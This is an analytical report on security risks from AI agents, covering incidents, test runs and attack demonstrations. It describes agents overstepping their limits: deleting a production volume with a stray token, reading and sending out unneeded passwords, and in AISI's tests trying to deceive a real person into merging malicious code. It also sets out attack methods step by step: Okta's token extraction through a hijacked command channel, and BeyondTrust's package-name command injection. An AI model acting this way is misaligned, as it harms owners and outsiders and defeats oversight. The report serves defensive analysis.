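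One of the rules that the agent listed does not quite fit, either. It forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them, but the agent sent its request to Railway without using Git. Whoever wrote the rule was evidently thinking about lost code and may never have considered a hosting company's interface.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful and that users had requested narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed. A customer could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

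Both may be partly right. The limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, and he mentions detailed permissions for particular operations only for OAuth grants to outside applications. A token limited to staging would presumably have failed against a production volume. But PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live services, and a production token might still have been able to delete the volume.

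Railway has since changed its interface so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours, as its dashboard already allowed. Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as approval by text message. Railway's change has the advantage of working even if nobody notices the danger beforehand, although somebody must still notice the deletion within two days.

Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no token on the user's disk. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The agent in April bypassed the routes Railway had designed for agents, and it could have done the same with an MCP server connected if the old token had still been in its file.

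### A coding assistant and a missing file

In the second case, a coding assistant exposed live passwords, according to *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026), published in November 2026. TechRadar's Danish version, *"Jeg har lækket hemmeligheder": En AI-agent tilstod sit eget datalæk*, has the fuller text. The findings come from the security company NordLayer, whose monitoring product AI Scout observed the assistant's sessions. NordLayer benefits from stories that show a need for monitoring, and TechRadar does not name the company where the leak happened. Nobody outside NordLayer appears to have confirmed the account.

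A quality assurance engineer asked the assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to a settings file for an access token to GitLab, a code-hosting service. The file also contained passwords for production systems, a token for an internal personnel system and a login for a business analytics tool. The assistant needed only the GitLab token, but in ten separate sessions over three weeks it read the whole file and passed the contents to an outside AI service.

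Later the assistant had to work in another copy of the project, where the settings file was missing. It searched elsewhere on the computer instead of stopping to report the problem, and found more passwords that it should not have read. When it reviewed what had happened, it acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the exposed credentials.

For most assistants, the model runs on another company's servers, so everything the assistant reads goes there. The passwords therefore leaked in the sense that they left the engineer's company, but TechRadar reports no sign that anyone misused them. How serious this is depends on the contract with the AI provider and on how long the provider keeps its customers' text.

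The ten ordinary sessions may matter more than the search that made the headline. During those sessions the assistant followed the project's instructions, and the fault lay with whoever had put four kinds of access into one file. The search resembles the PocketOS case, where a step also failed because something was missing or didn't match, and the agent looked for another credential. A good engineer would often do the same, but would usually know to leave a personnel system's token alone.

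In another case NordLayer described, the initiative came from an employee, who wanted an assistant to read pages in Confluence, a documentation system. The company's MCP connection seemed to block the pages, so the employee asked if an API token would work instead. The assistant confirmed that it did, and the token bypassed the restriction. An administrator who had approved only the MCP connection would have had no reason to expect this.

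### The AI Security Institute's test runs

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions outside a test that affected real people and organizations. The test measured how well seven models could solve a cyber security challenge on a simulated network, and agents took such actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 of these actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive a real person into accepting malicious code into a public software project, but he refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions.

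Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. According to AISI, they did so because they kept looking for ways to complete a difficult task. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, which probably encouraged it to try ones that weren't permitted. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

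These numbers are weak evidence of how often a company's agent would do the same. Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs and took part in 43 overall, a rate of about one in five. But the runs were not independent, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and reused things that earlier ones had left behind.

The setting also differed from a company's. AISI gave the agents an offensive task and open internet access, and arranged for the developers' filters against cyber misuse to be off. The agents had no explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone, and AISI can't be sure when they recognized that the people they contacted were real. A support agent would have an ordinary task, a model with its filters on, and usually a short list of tools.

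A company is in one respect more exposed than AISI was, because it has already connected the support agent to the customer database and the code, so the agent doesn't need to break out to reach them. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, and none of them tried to break out. The test runs are better evidence that a capable model may cross an unstated boundary than that it would attack its owner's systems.

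### What the cyber security agencies advise

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies behind the May guidance, summarized it in a blog post that New Business republished. On 20 August, after the AISI incident and others, the NCSC added its own interim advice, which formal guidance will replace. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* and Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* describe the interim advice. All this advice would change the support agent a good deal.

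| Subject | Advice | Effect on the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Give the agent the least access its task needs, for the shortest time, and never unrestricted access to sensitive data | It can no longer read every customer's record and every repository |
| Credentials | Replace long-lived secrets with temporary ones that expire when the job ends. Count API keys, OAuth grants and logged-in sessions as part of the agent's reach | The shared database account and the engineer's token have to go, and somebody has to look for stray tokens |
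| Sandboxing | Run the agent in an isolated environment that blocks network connections by default and allows only approved ones | It can connect to the ticket service, the database and the code host, but not to cloud storage |
| Ownership | Settle before deployment who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it | One named person sees all four credentials together |
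| Shutdown | Be able to halt the agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model | Somebody on duty can stop it without first finding out which team runs it |

Professional Security reports that the NCSC's August advice is to sandbox every agent, while Infosecurity Magazine mentions sandboxing only for higher-risk uses. The NCSC also warns that an agent may find weaknesses in its sandbox, and it tells companies not to rely only on the safeguards inside a model or agent framework. Crane had already reached the same conclusion from his own loss, writing that instructions to a model are advice and that enforcement has to happen in the token system and the services.

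The joint guidance also says that agents should stop and refer uncertain situations to a person, and that a person should approve any action that is high-impact or hard to reverse. The people who design or operate the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In the PocketOS case, an agent following the first rule would have reported the credential mismatch. But that rule only works if the agent treats the situation as uncertain, and an agent that guesses wrongly may not. The second rule is more reliable because Railway or PocketOS could have enforced it without relying on the model.

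Most of this is ordinary security practice, and the agencies want companies to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. The agencies go beyond ordinary practice by asking companies to assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out a support agent that reads customers' invoices, along with many agents that companies already run. Companies will probably interpret "low-risk" generously instead.

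The agencies have no product to sell, so their advice is more credible than a vendor's, but they don't show that it works. The scenarios in the joint guidance are invented, and the agencies acknowledge that methods for testing agent security are still immature.

### How far an agent resembles an insider

Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a security vendor, tells Professional Security that deploying an agent amounts to "onboarding a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission". Many of the measures companies use against human insiders transfer easily to agents. A dishonest or careless employee already has a valid login, so stronger login checks don't help. Companies instead limit each person's access to what the job requires, require a second person for dangerous actions, and keep logs that the person can't edit. The joint guidance recommends all of these for agents, including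 isolating them in environments where they cannot write to the logs.

Agents differ from human insiders in motive. Investigators look for employees with debts, grievances or a new job at a competitor, and the threat of dismissal or prosecution deters some employees. None of this applies to an agent that deletes a volume to get past an error. In the cases above, the agents caused harm by persisting with the tasks people had given them, so they look more like overeager employees than disloyal ones. Whether a model could have goals of its own that conflict with its owner's is a separate question, and disputed. The agencies state that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, including about their own capabilities, but they give no example from a company.

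Companies also check people before they trust them, and the nearest equivalent for an agent is testing. The agencies point out that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so a clean test record is weaker evidence than it appears. Job interviews have much the same flaw, since candidates may also behave differently when they are being assessed.

An agent learns from mistakes less reliably than a person does. An employee told that she had been sending passwords to an outside company would probably remember it the next day. NordLayer's assistant read the same file in ten sessions because a new session usually starts without the experience of earlier ones. Vakaris Noreika, a security specialist at NordLayer, notes that agents don't know a company's rules because the company hasn't trained them as it trains employees. A company can write its rules into the agent's instructions, but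 PocketOS did this and its agent still broke them.

In the PocketOS case, the agent's speed mattered more in the steps before the deletion than in the deletion that made headlines. A tired administrator could have sent the same request just as quickly, but would first have had to find a token and work out the right request. That would have given them several chances to pause, and they might have mentioned the problem to a colleague. An agent goes through these steps without stopping, and a company may have dozens of agents doing so at once. The NCSC warns that actions can occur faster than people can meaningfully review them. Whether defenders can still intervene in time is a separate question.

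Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices the mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. He works for a hosting company that many agents use, so he has probably seen more of this than most people, but he offers no figures. Crane's post describes no further damage after the deletion.

The comparison between agents and human insiders fails most clearly on accountability. A company can discipline or sue an employee, and that prospect influences what employees do. The NCSC says people remain accountable for deploying the agent, for its access and safeguards, and for what it does. In practice, several companies are usually involved, and each can blame another. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Abdelwahab pointed to the broad token and the looseness of agents in general.

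The same thing happened when Claude Code settings files containing developers' passwords ended up in public repositories. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, acknowledged the problem and said the company was looking into ways to prevent it. He also argued that developers must have added the exposed files to their projects by hand, because Claude Code configures Git to ignore them. Both points can be true, but neither helps a developer whose database password is public. PocketOS's customers were in a simpler position because they dealt with Crane, who had to help them.

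Naming an owner in advance at least settles who inside the company is accountable for what the agent does. For agents that act outside the company, the NCSC also wants others to be able to trace their activity easily to whoever runs them. An outsider who receives strange requests would then know whom to contact.

### Whether these are configuration errors with a new actor

Many engineers think the insider label makes an ordinary mistake sound mysterious. PocketOS kept a token with unrestricted access in a file, and Railway let one request delete a production volume. *Empty Pockets*, published on the software-blunder site The Daily WTF, expresses disbelief that PocketOS stored such a token at all. Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, argues in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) that the agent did not go rogue but "guessed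 wrong with root access", meaning unlimited access. A careless contractor or a faulty script with the same token could have done the same damage, without prompting a new kind of threat model.

The objection is right about the remedy. In both company cases, a narrower credential stored in a safer place would have prevented the harm, whatever the agent's reasons. The objection also guards against the risk that companies will treat an agent's behaviour as the cause and neglect permissions they could fix quickly.

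It is less convincing about how a company would find the error beforehand. The token was harmless while only its intended program used it. A faulty script would have stopped at the credential mismatch and printed an error message. A contractor might have searched other files for a token, but PocketOS could have expected him to ask before deleting anything. A reviewer who considered only thieves would have checked whether outsiders could read the file. The agent could read it because its job included reading the project's files, and a reviewer would see that access as a problem only after counting the agent as a possible source of harm.

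Will Madden of Prisma, which makes database tools and would profit from better ones, offers a more interesting version of the objection. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) blames such disasters on tools rather than agents, and thinks people should be able to hand database work to an agent without losing everything. But a tool that stays safe whatever an agent tries has to be designed for an agent that will sometimes try something destructive. Madden therefore rejects the insider view's description of the problem but ends up with most of its design rules.

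The objection applies somewhat less to AISI's results, because agents crossed boundaries even in some runs where AISI had set the task correctly. But the open internet connection was also a configuration choice, and AISI now intends to restrict it. After any harmful action, anyone can call it a configuration error by naming the permission that allowed it. To prevent the next one, a company has to know which permissions an agent will need and which it will misuse, and that may be impossible for work that nobody can specify in advance.

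So far, the evidence for the fourth view consists of one well-documented deletion, one vendor's account of a leak and a set of deliberately permissive tests. That is enough to justify adding a line to a threat model, but not to estimate how often agents cause harm unprompted. The deletion and the leak both involved coding agents, which work in developers' files, where stray credentials are common. An agent confined to a few tools would have fewer chances to find one.

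Listing the agent as an insider in the threat model takes little extra work, because the same permissions determine the damage whether or not anyone is attacking. Railway's interface would have handled the agent's request to delete the volume the same way if a stranger's text had prompted it.

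## Whether attackers still need to break in

The four views largely agree that an agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do. They disagree about what an attacker must do to use those permissions. On the conservative view, he still has to steal a credential or exploit a flaw, while on the misdirection view he may only have to write a ticket that misdirects the agent.

The dispute over whether attackers still need to break in is partly about words. Suppose breaking in means using access that nobody gave you, through a stolen credential, a hijacked account or a software flaw. A customer who files a ticket hasn't broken in, whatever the ticket contains, because the company invited him to file it. If the agent then posts another customer's invoices in its reply, he has obtained them without a break-in, and the Supabase and GitHub demonstrations show that this sort of leak can happen.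 The rest of the dispute is about how often criminals do this, and so how much weight it deserves relative to credential theft.

### The steps an agent removes

An ordinary intrusion has about five steps. The attacker gains a foothold, usually on one machine or in one account. He steals the credentials he finds there, escalates to an account with more rights, moves to the systems he wants, and then acts, for example by copying a database. The table compares this with the theft of a vendor's token, as in the Drift campaign, and with a ticket that misdirects the support agent.

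| Step | Intrusion into a company's network | Theft of a vendor's token | Ticket that misdirects the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothold | Exploit a flaw or deceive an employee | Break into the vendor | File a ticket |
| Credential theft | Search the machine for passwords and keys | Copy the token | None, because the host program attaches the agent's own credential |
| Escalation | Find an account with more rights | None, if the grant is broad | None, if the agent has more access than the attacker |
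| Movement | Log in to other machines | Search the stolen data for more secrets | Have the agent use its other tools |
| Action | Copy or destroy data | Export data with the token | Have the agent fetch data and send it out |

In the last column, the attacker steals no credential, so defences that depend on a credential being in the wrong hands, such as bound tokens, don't help. Where the attacker can move depends on which tools somebody connected to the agent. One ticket to the support agent could lead to both the customer database and the source code, which an ordinary intruder would have to reach separately.

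Letting attackers skip privilege escalation matters less than it may seem. According to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, 83% of the privilege escalation incidents in Verizon's breach data involved no exploited vulnerability. Attackers often relied on misconfigured systems and excessive permissions instead. CIS publishes guidelines for configuring systems, so it has reason to emphasize misconfiguration, but the figure suggests that escalation seldom required much technical skill before agents arrived.

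An attacker who plants instructions in a ticket has less control than one who breaks in. He depends on the model following his instructions and on the agent having some way to send him the result. He usually can't see which tools the agent has, so he has to guess what to ask for and learn from the replies. The Drift attackers, by contrast, could count each customer's records before deciding what to export. He also can't run his own software, and his influence normally ends with the session unless the agent has stored his text somewhere it will read again, whereas an intruder with a foothold can look around for weeks.

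### Five points of leverage

Between a full intrusion and a misleading ticket there are several other ways to gain control of an agent or its access.

| Point | What the attacker must control | What he gains | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | A ticket, email, issue or web page | Whatever the agent's tools can read or change, if the model complies | Keep untrusted text from choosing actions, and limit the agent to the permissions of the person it serves |
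| Vendor that holds the grants | The place where the vendor stores its tokens | Data from every customer who connected, until somebody revokes the tokens | Narrow grants, tokens bound to a key, and quick revocation |
| Channel that commands the agent | The owner's messaging account | The agent as its owner uses it, often with its memory and settings | Company sign-in for the channel, and separate approval before the agent touches secrets |
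| Environment and packages | A package, or a value that ends up in a command | Commands that run beside the agent, and any credential available there | Patches, a fixed list of packages, and few permissions for the environment |
| Shared agent | Any account that may prompt it | The access of the person who created it | Run each request with the permissions of the person who makes it |

Criminals have done the most visible damage through vendors. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, describes how attackers in 2025 broke into software vendors to steal the tokens and keys that connected the vendors to their customers. In some cases they used tokens stolen in earlier intrusions. The report also mentions connections with far more access than they needed, such as one meant only for reading logs that could edit or delete storage.

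An attacker can also get an OAuth grant without stealing it. In the first half of 2025, a group that Mandiant tracks as UNC6040 called employees and persuaded them to authorize a modified, attacker-controlled copy of a legitimate business application. The authorization server would have treated this as ordinary consent. Stronger passwords would not have helped, because the employees logged in and approved the application themselves. Mandiant recommends letting users authorize only applications that the company has checked.

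A shared agent can give attackers access that they would otherwise need to escalate privileges to get. Obsidian Security's *Non-Human Identity Management* (2026) explains that an agent often runs on its creator's credentials, and that some platforms use those credentials for everyone who prompts the agent. Suppose a finance manager builds an agent to summarize contracts and shares it with the whole company. If the manager's account can read salaries, an intern, or a criminal with an intern's password, could ask the agent about them.

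Obsidian Security points out that access reviews miss this because they check who holds a permission, and the intern holds none. Obsidian sells tools for finding such agents and gives no figures on how often anyone has abused one, but the mechanism is clear, and the intersection rule would stop it. The attacker in this example still has to break in, but even the least privileged account in the company is enough.

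Security teams have less experience with the other two points in the table, the command channel and the environment. Researchers have tested both.

### Okta's test of a hijacked command channel

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. It can read and write files, search the web and, if the owner allows it, run commands. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes tests of OpenClaw at Okta, which sells login systems and now a product for managing agents.

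In the main test scenario, the owner had given OpenClaw full access to a Mac, including the Keychain, which stores passwords and tokens. The owner commanded the agent through the messaging app Telegram, and an attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack took three steps.

1. The attacker asked the agent to retrieve an OAuth token but not to show it in Telegram, since that would be a security risk. The agent praised this caution and displayed the refresh token in a terminal window on the owner's computer, which the attacker could not see.
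2. The attacker sent a reset command. The agent restarted without its earlier conversation, and it had nothing in its long-term memory, so it had no record of what was in the window.
3. The attacker asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent took one and posted it in the Telegram chat, with the token in it.

Either request alone might have been acceptable from the real owner, but the combination was dangerous, and the reset had erased the information the model needed to notice this. Anyone with the owner's powers over the agent can also edit its memory files, so an attacker on this channel could plant false memories as well as delete true ones. Models that become more suspicious during a long conversation, as Okta found with Claude, lose that advantage if the attacker can end the conversation at will.

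The test doesn't show how likely such an attack is to work, because Kirk and Daly describe one successful sequence and don't count failed attempts. They also started with an account they assumed had been hijacked and an agent whose owner had given it access to everything. Kirk said in IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* that anyone trying to trick an agent has to work "long and slow". Other results varied with the model. Claude models often recognized suspicious requests, and one refused to provide code that would have exposed credentials in its context. But when the researchers asked a small model with its safety training removed only to fill in a mock pie shop's inquiry form, it entered every credential it held in the email field.

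A less dramatic result is probably closer to ordinary office life. The researchers had a model play an IT helpdesk administrator on a computer whose user had earlier clicked "always allow" for certain Keychain items. The agent retrieved a Wi-Fi password and sent it over Telegram. As with the saved commands in Claude Code, a person approved something once for convenience, and the approval still applied after circumstances changed.

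The attacker in the Telegram scenario broke into a messaging account and needed no malware on the computer. The company may not control that account if an employee set up the agent with her own. The company's login system can require a second factor and block unusual locations, but those checks don't apply to a message in a private chat. Companies should either protect the channel as carefully as a login to the computer itself or give the agent so little access that a hijacked channel does little harm. Kirk and Daly mainly recommend limiting access, along with storing secrets centrally and having a way to shut agents down.

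### BeyondTrust's test of a package name

AWS's Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running agents. Its Code Interpreter gives an agent a sandbox in which to run code. The agent can install extra Python libraries through a helper function, install_packages(), which puts the library's name into a command and sends the command to the sandbox.

Sergio Garcia of BeyondTrust, which sells tools for controlling privileged accounts, found that a specially written package name could carry a second command. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) explains that the function rejected names containing any of five special command-line characters but accepted a line break. If a name consisted of "pandas", a line break and a command, the sandbox received two lines and ran both.

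AWS released a repaired version in April 2026. It checked each name against a pattern for legitimate names, but the pattern allowed almost anything inside square brackets, where Python users list a library's optional extras. Garcia put a command inside the brackets, and the sandbox ran it before the installation began. AWS's July version uses a stricter pattern and puts quotation marks around each name so that the command line treats it as plain text. Each flaw scored 7.3 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 8.4 on a newer one.

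The commands ran inside the sandbox, as AWS intended for code from an agent. But a customer can attach an execution role to the Code Interpreter, a set of permissions that its code can use elsewhere in AWS. If a role was attached, Garcia's commands could obtain its temporary credentials. These expire quickly, but an attacker who can still run commands in the sandbox can presumably get new ones. The damage depends on what the role permits, and a role that can only read one folder of test files would give an attacker little.

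AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), its notice about the first flaw, emphasizes different dangers. A crafted name could include installer options that fetch packages from a server the attacker chose or expose files from the sandbox. The notice, published on 17 June, advised customers to upgrade to the latest version. The second flaw affected every version before July's, so customers who upgraded promptly were still exposed to it for about a month.

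AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) followed on 23 July and describes the attacker as a remote user who has already logged in, which does limit who can exploit the flaw. It advises customers who can't upgrade to keep untrusted or model-generated input away from the function. The advice implies that an attacker may have influenced the model's output. Suppose a customer's ticket claims that a bug appears only with a certain library, and gives a crafted name for it. An agent trying to reproduce the bug might pass that name to the function, and someone who could only file tickets would then have commands running in the company's sandbox.

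Garcia's team exploited a software flaw, which is how many ordinary intrusions start, although Garcia says it "didn't need to break into anything". He is right in the sense that he stole no password. Upgrading closed the hole once AWS had found the right fix, but no upgrade will reliably stop a ticket's text from misleading a model. The test therefore supports the conservative view more than his remark suggests. The crafted name can come from new sources, though, because a fixed program would normally install a list of libraries that its programmer wrote.

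BeyondTrust (2026) had already reported in March 2026 that a network mode in the same sandbox, which AWS had advertised as completely isolated, still allowed lookups of internet addresses. An attacker could use these lookups to send commands in and carry data out. AWS took further steps after publication, and in April BeyondTrust updated its post to say that data could no longer leave this way. Both findings come from a company that benefits from concern about credentials, but AWS confirmed the flaws in the helper function and credited Garcia with the discovery.

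### What the breach statistics count

Mandiant bases its statistics on more than 500,000 hours of work on intrusions in 2025. The shares below cover the intrusions for which it could identify the initial infection vector, the route by which the attacker first got in. The second column covers intrusions into companies' cloud systems, where most of the credentials discussed here are useful.

| Route | All intrusions | Cloud intrusions | Where an attack on an agent might fit |
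|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 32% | 6% | The package name |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% | A phone call that obtains an OAuth grant |
| Prior compromise by another group | 10% | Not listed | |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% | A token from a public file, or one that an agent leaked |
| Compromised website | 8% | Not listed | |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% | Perhaps an email that misdirects an agent |
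| Malicious or careless insider | 6% | 14% | Nowhere, because Mandiant's definition covers only people |
| Compromise of a third party | 5% | 17% | The Drift campaign |
| Other | 13% | 9% | Anything else |

In the cloud, stolen credentials and third-party compromises together account for a third of the cases. Some of the voice phishing also belongs with them, since UNC6040 was after OAuth access. Credentials and grants are a large part of how criminals enter cloud systems, although the table doesn't separate machine credentials from employees' passwords.

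The table has no row for prompt injection because Mandiant doesn't define it as a route. Mandiant also doesn't think that AI had become a direct cause of breaches by 2025. In its view, the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. This is the best evidence for the conservative view, because it comes from people who investigate real intrusions. Mandiant does take injection seriously as a possibility. In the summary *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, mentions that the firm's staff now use prompt injection when clients hire them to test their defences.

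The other large dataset is Verizon's yearly breach report, whose 2026 edition analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break (2026). Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, while credential abuse fell to 13%. Part of the fall came from Verizon now counting pretexting, in which an attacker deceives people with an invented story, as a separate category. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that some experts warned against treating credential abuse as a secondary concern.

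Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) also states that a third party had some part in 48% of breaches, up 60%. This is compatible with Mandiant's 5% because Verizon counts any breach that involved another company, while Mandiant counts only those in which the attacker first got in through one. An intrusion through a flaw in a supplier's software could plausibly count toward both Verizon's 48% and Mandiant's 32%. Neither figure measures how often attackers stole a supplier's tokens.

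Verizon's announcement mentions AI as an aid to attackers, a source of automated web traffic and a place where employees put company secrets, but it doesn't mention agents that follow an outsider's instructions. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the use of unapproved AI tools was the third most common harmful but non-malicious insider action in Verizon's data on leaks, and that its share had grown fourfold in a year. These employees typed or uploaded the information themselves, so the figure is weak evidence about agents, beyond showing that companies often don't know which AI tools their staff use.

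Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, reports that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of the cases its investigators handled. An agent with too much access is also an identity weakness, so the figure would be just as high if attackers had misdirected agents in many of those cases. It therefore doesn't show that stolen credentials remain the main problem, although people sometimes use figures like this to argue that they do.

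### Criminal losses and researchers' demonstrations

The criminal losses described so far, from Drift and Vercel to the ARTEX campaigns, mostly began with stolen, exposed or guessed credentials. The attacks through text are mostly demonstrations by researchers, and the Okta and BeyondTrust tests harmed nobody either. Microsoft did observe real injection attempts in public repositories, but those attempts alone don't show that anyone suffered a loss.

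A demonstration shows that an attack is possible under conditions its designers chose, but not how many companies have the same conditions or whether criminals would bother when easier methods work. A criminal who can buy a stolen session token has no reason to write forty versions of a ticket. Security companies also have a strong incentive to publish frightening demonstrations and none to publish failed attempts.

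One criminal case from Mandiant's report falls between the two groups. Attackers planted malware called QUIETVAULT through a compromised software package. It checked whether the machine's owner had installed command-line AI tools. If so, it prompted them to search for configuration files, then tried to collect tokens for GitHub and for npm, a service that distributes software packages. It copied any it found to a public repository. The attackers were using the victim's own AI tool, with whatever access its owner had given it. But they had already broken in, and they prompted the tool directly instead of hiding instructions in something it read.

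The statistics might miss attacks through text, mainly because nobody has to classify them as such. Suppose a misled agent posts a database password in a ticket, as in the Supabase demonstration, and the attacker logs in with it a week later. An investigator would probably find the login first. Mandiant's category of stolen credentials typically covers incidents in which the first evidence of malicious activity is a login with valid credentials, so this case would be counted as theft. To trace the attack back to the agent, the investigator would have to connect the login with a ticket that looked like any other, and the company would need to have kept the text that the model read.

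Other attacks may never reach an investigator. Mandiant's cases come from organizations that knew or suspected something was wrong. Kutscher reports that 52% of them first noticed the malicious activity themselves, and the rest learned of it from outsiders. In the Americas, attackers notified the victim in 17% of cases, through ransom notes or demands for money. When a customer obtains a competitor's invoices from a support agent, the competitor receives no ransom note, and every system involved records a permitted request.

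Both datasets cover 2025, and Verizon notes that its data predate the latest advances in AI models. The GitHub product in Noma's test became available only in 2026. If few companies that year ran agents that read strangers' text and held valuable credentials, few could have lost data that way, however easy the attack was.

These reasons don't justify assuming a large number of undetected attacks. Criminals who steal data usually want money for it, and those who extort their victims have to reveal themselves. A wave of thefts through agents would leave many companies with an extortion demand and no sign of an intruder, and investigators would start to ask why. Security vendors would also compete to announce the first major case. Attacks through text seem more likely to have been rare in 2025 than common and invisible, though a modest number could have gone unnoticed.

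For most companies, that makes stolen and exposed credentials the more urgent problem. But most victims in the 2025 data probably had no agent that, like the support agent, answered strangers and could read every customer's record. The data therefore hardly measure the risk of running one, and a company that does can estimate that risk better by sending its own agent hostile tickets than by reading breach reports.

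### Evidence that would settle it

A single well-documented crime could refute the claim that attackers always need to break in. The attacker would have had only the access of a customer or member of the public, and would not have used leaked agent credentials or a software flaw. The company's records would include both the attacker's text and the calls the agent then made. Demonstrations already meet most of these conditions, so such a case would surprise few researchers, but it would show that a criminal had found the method worth using.

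Only a count of cases would show how common the method is. Incident-response companies could add a category for agents that acted on an outsider's instructions, and record for each case whether anyone had presented a stolen credential. If investigators examined 300 independent breaches at companies whose agents read outsiders' text and found that none had started that way, they could be about 95% confident that the true share was below 1%. With 30 such breaches, they could only rule out a share above roughly 10% at the same confidence level. Both results assume that the investigators would have recognized the attack, which requires logs that many companies may not keep.

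Some companies will move to federation and hardware-bound tokens, which should make theft much less rewarding, and the most telling comparison would follow them after the change. If their losses through agents fall close to zero, the conservative view was right about what attackers need. If criminals turn to tickets, emails and shared agents instead, they had been stealing tokens only because it was easier.

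## Whether permissions can be kept narrow for work not known in advance

Supporters of all four views ask for least privilege because an agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do. They say less about whether an agent restricted this way can still do useful work.

An engineer can list the billing program's calls from its code, but nobody can do this for the support agent when its credentials are created. A ticket about PDF exports may need one customer's version number and one source file, or it may concern a storage limit in a different system. If the company grants too few permissions, the agent fails on some tickets, but if it grants whatever any ticket might need, an attacker who takes over the agent during any ticket gets all of those permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that an agent also chooses among routes to the same goal.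 For example, it could check an invoice itself or send it to an outside service, and only the second route requires permission to disclose the customer's data.

A task may not even have a single narrowest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permission catalogues that Microsoft and Google publish. Google's catalogue lists the scopes that authorize each operation in 517 of its interfaces. Where it lists several scopes for one operation, any one of them is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. An agent might, for example, be able to find a colleague's phone number in either the staff directory or the user's own contacts. Permission to read one does not include permission to read the other, so someone has to judge which is less sensitive.

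Companies were already bad at keeping permissions narrow before they used agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Workflows are mostly scripts, so their owners could have listed the calls in advance and limited access to match.

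### How broad agents' access is

The password-manager company 1Password commissioned an online survey of 1,000 full-time employees at American firms with at least 250 staff, conducted from 26 May to 3 June 2026. Half worked in IT or security and half in development or engineering. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports that agents reached unapproved data at 41% of organizations, and that across every kind of data they reached roughly twice what the company had approved. Among the developers, 40% gave agents access that stayed valid after the task ended.

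These are employees' impressions. Atwell concedes that nobody can offer more than a best guess about what agents are accessing, so "twice" is not a measurement. In the survey, 27% of respondents reported a security incident or breach from non-human identities with too much access, rising to 33% among developers who use agents. Both figures cover machine credentials of every kind, including ones that no agent ever used. 1Password also has a commercial interest, since it is building a broker for agents' credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*.

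Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* uses data from its customers' systems rather than a survey. It covers what the company calls agentic chatbots, assistants that employees build on platforms such as ChatGPT and connect to company systems. Of these, 65.4% had never been used but still had live access. The chatbots used hard-coded credentials rather than OAuth for 51% of their external actions, and 41% of those with external tools could both read and write. The company doesn't state how many customers or chatbots it examined. It sells tools for managing agents' identities, and firms that buy such a product may not be typical.

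Anyone who copies a chatbot's hard-coded key can use it, even if nobody prompts the chatbot and so nobody can misdirect it. In *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, an April 2026 interview in Help Net Security, Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, says the people who build these chatbots often know about passwords and API keys but not OAuth. Pasting in a key is the fastest way to make a demonstration work.

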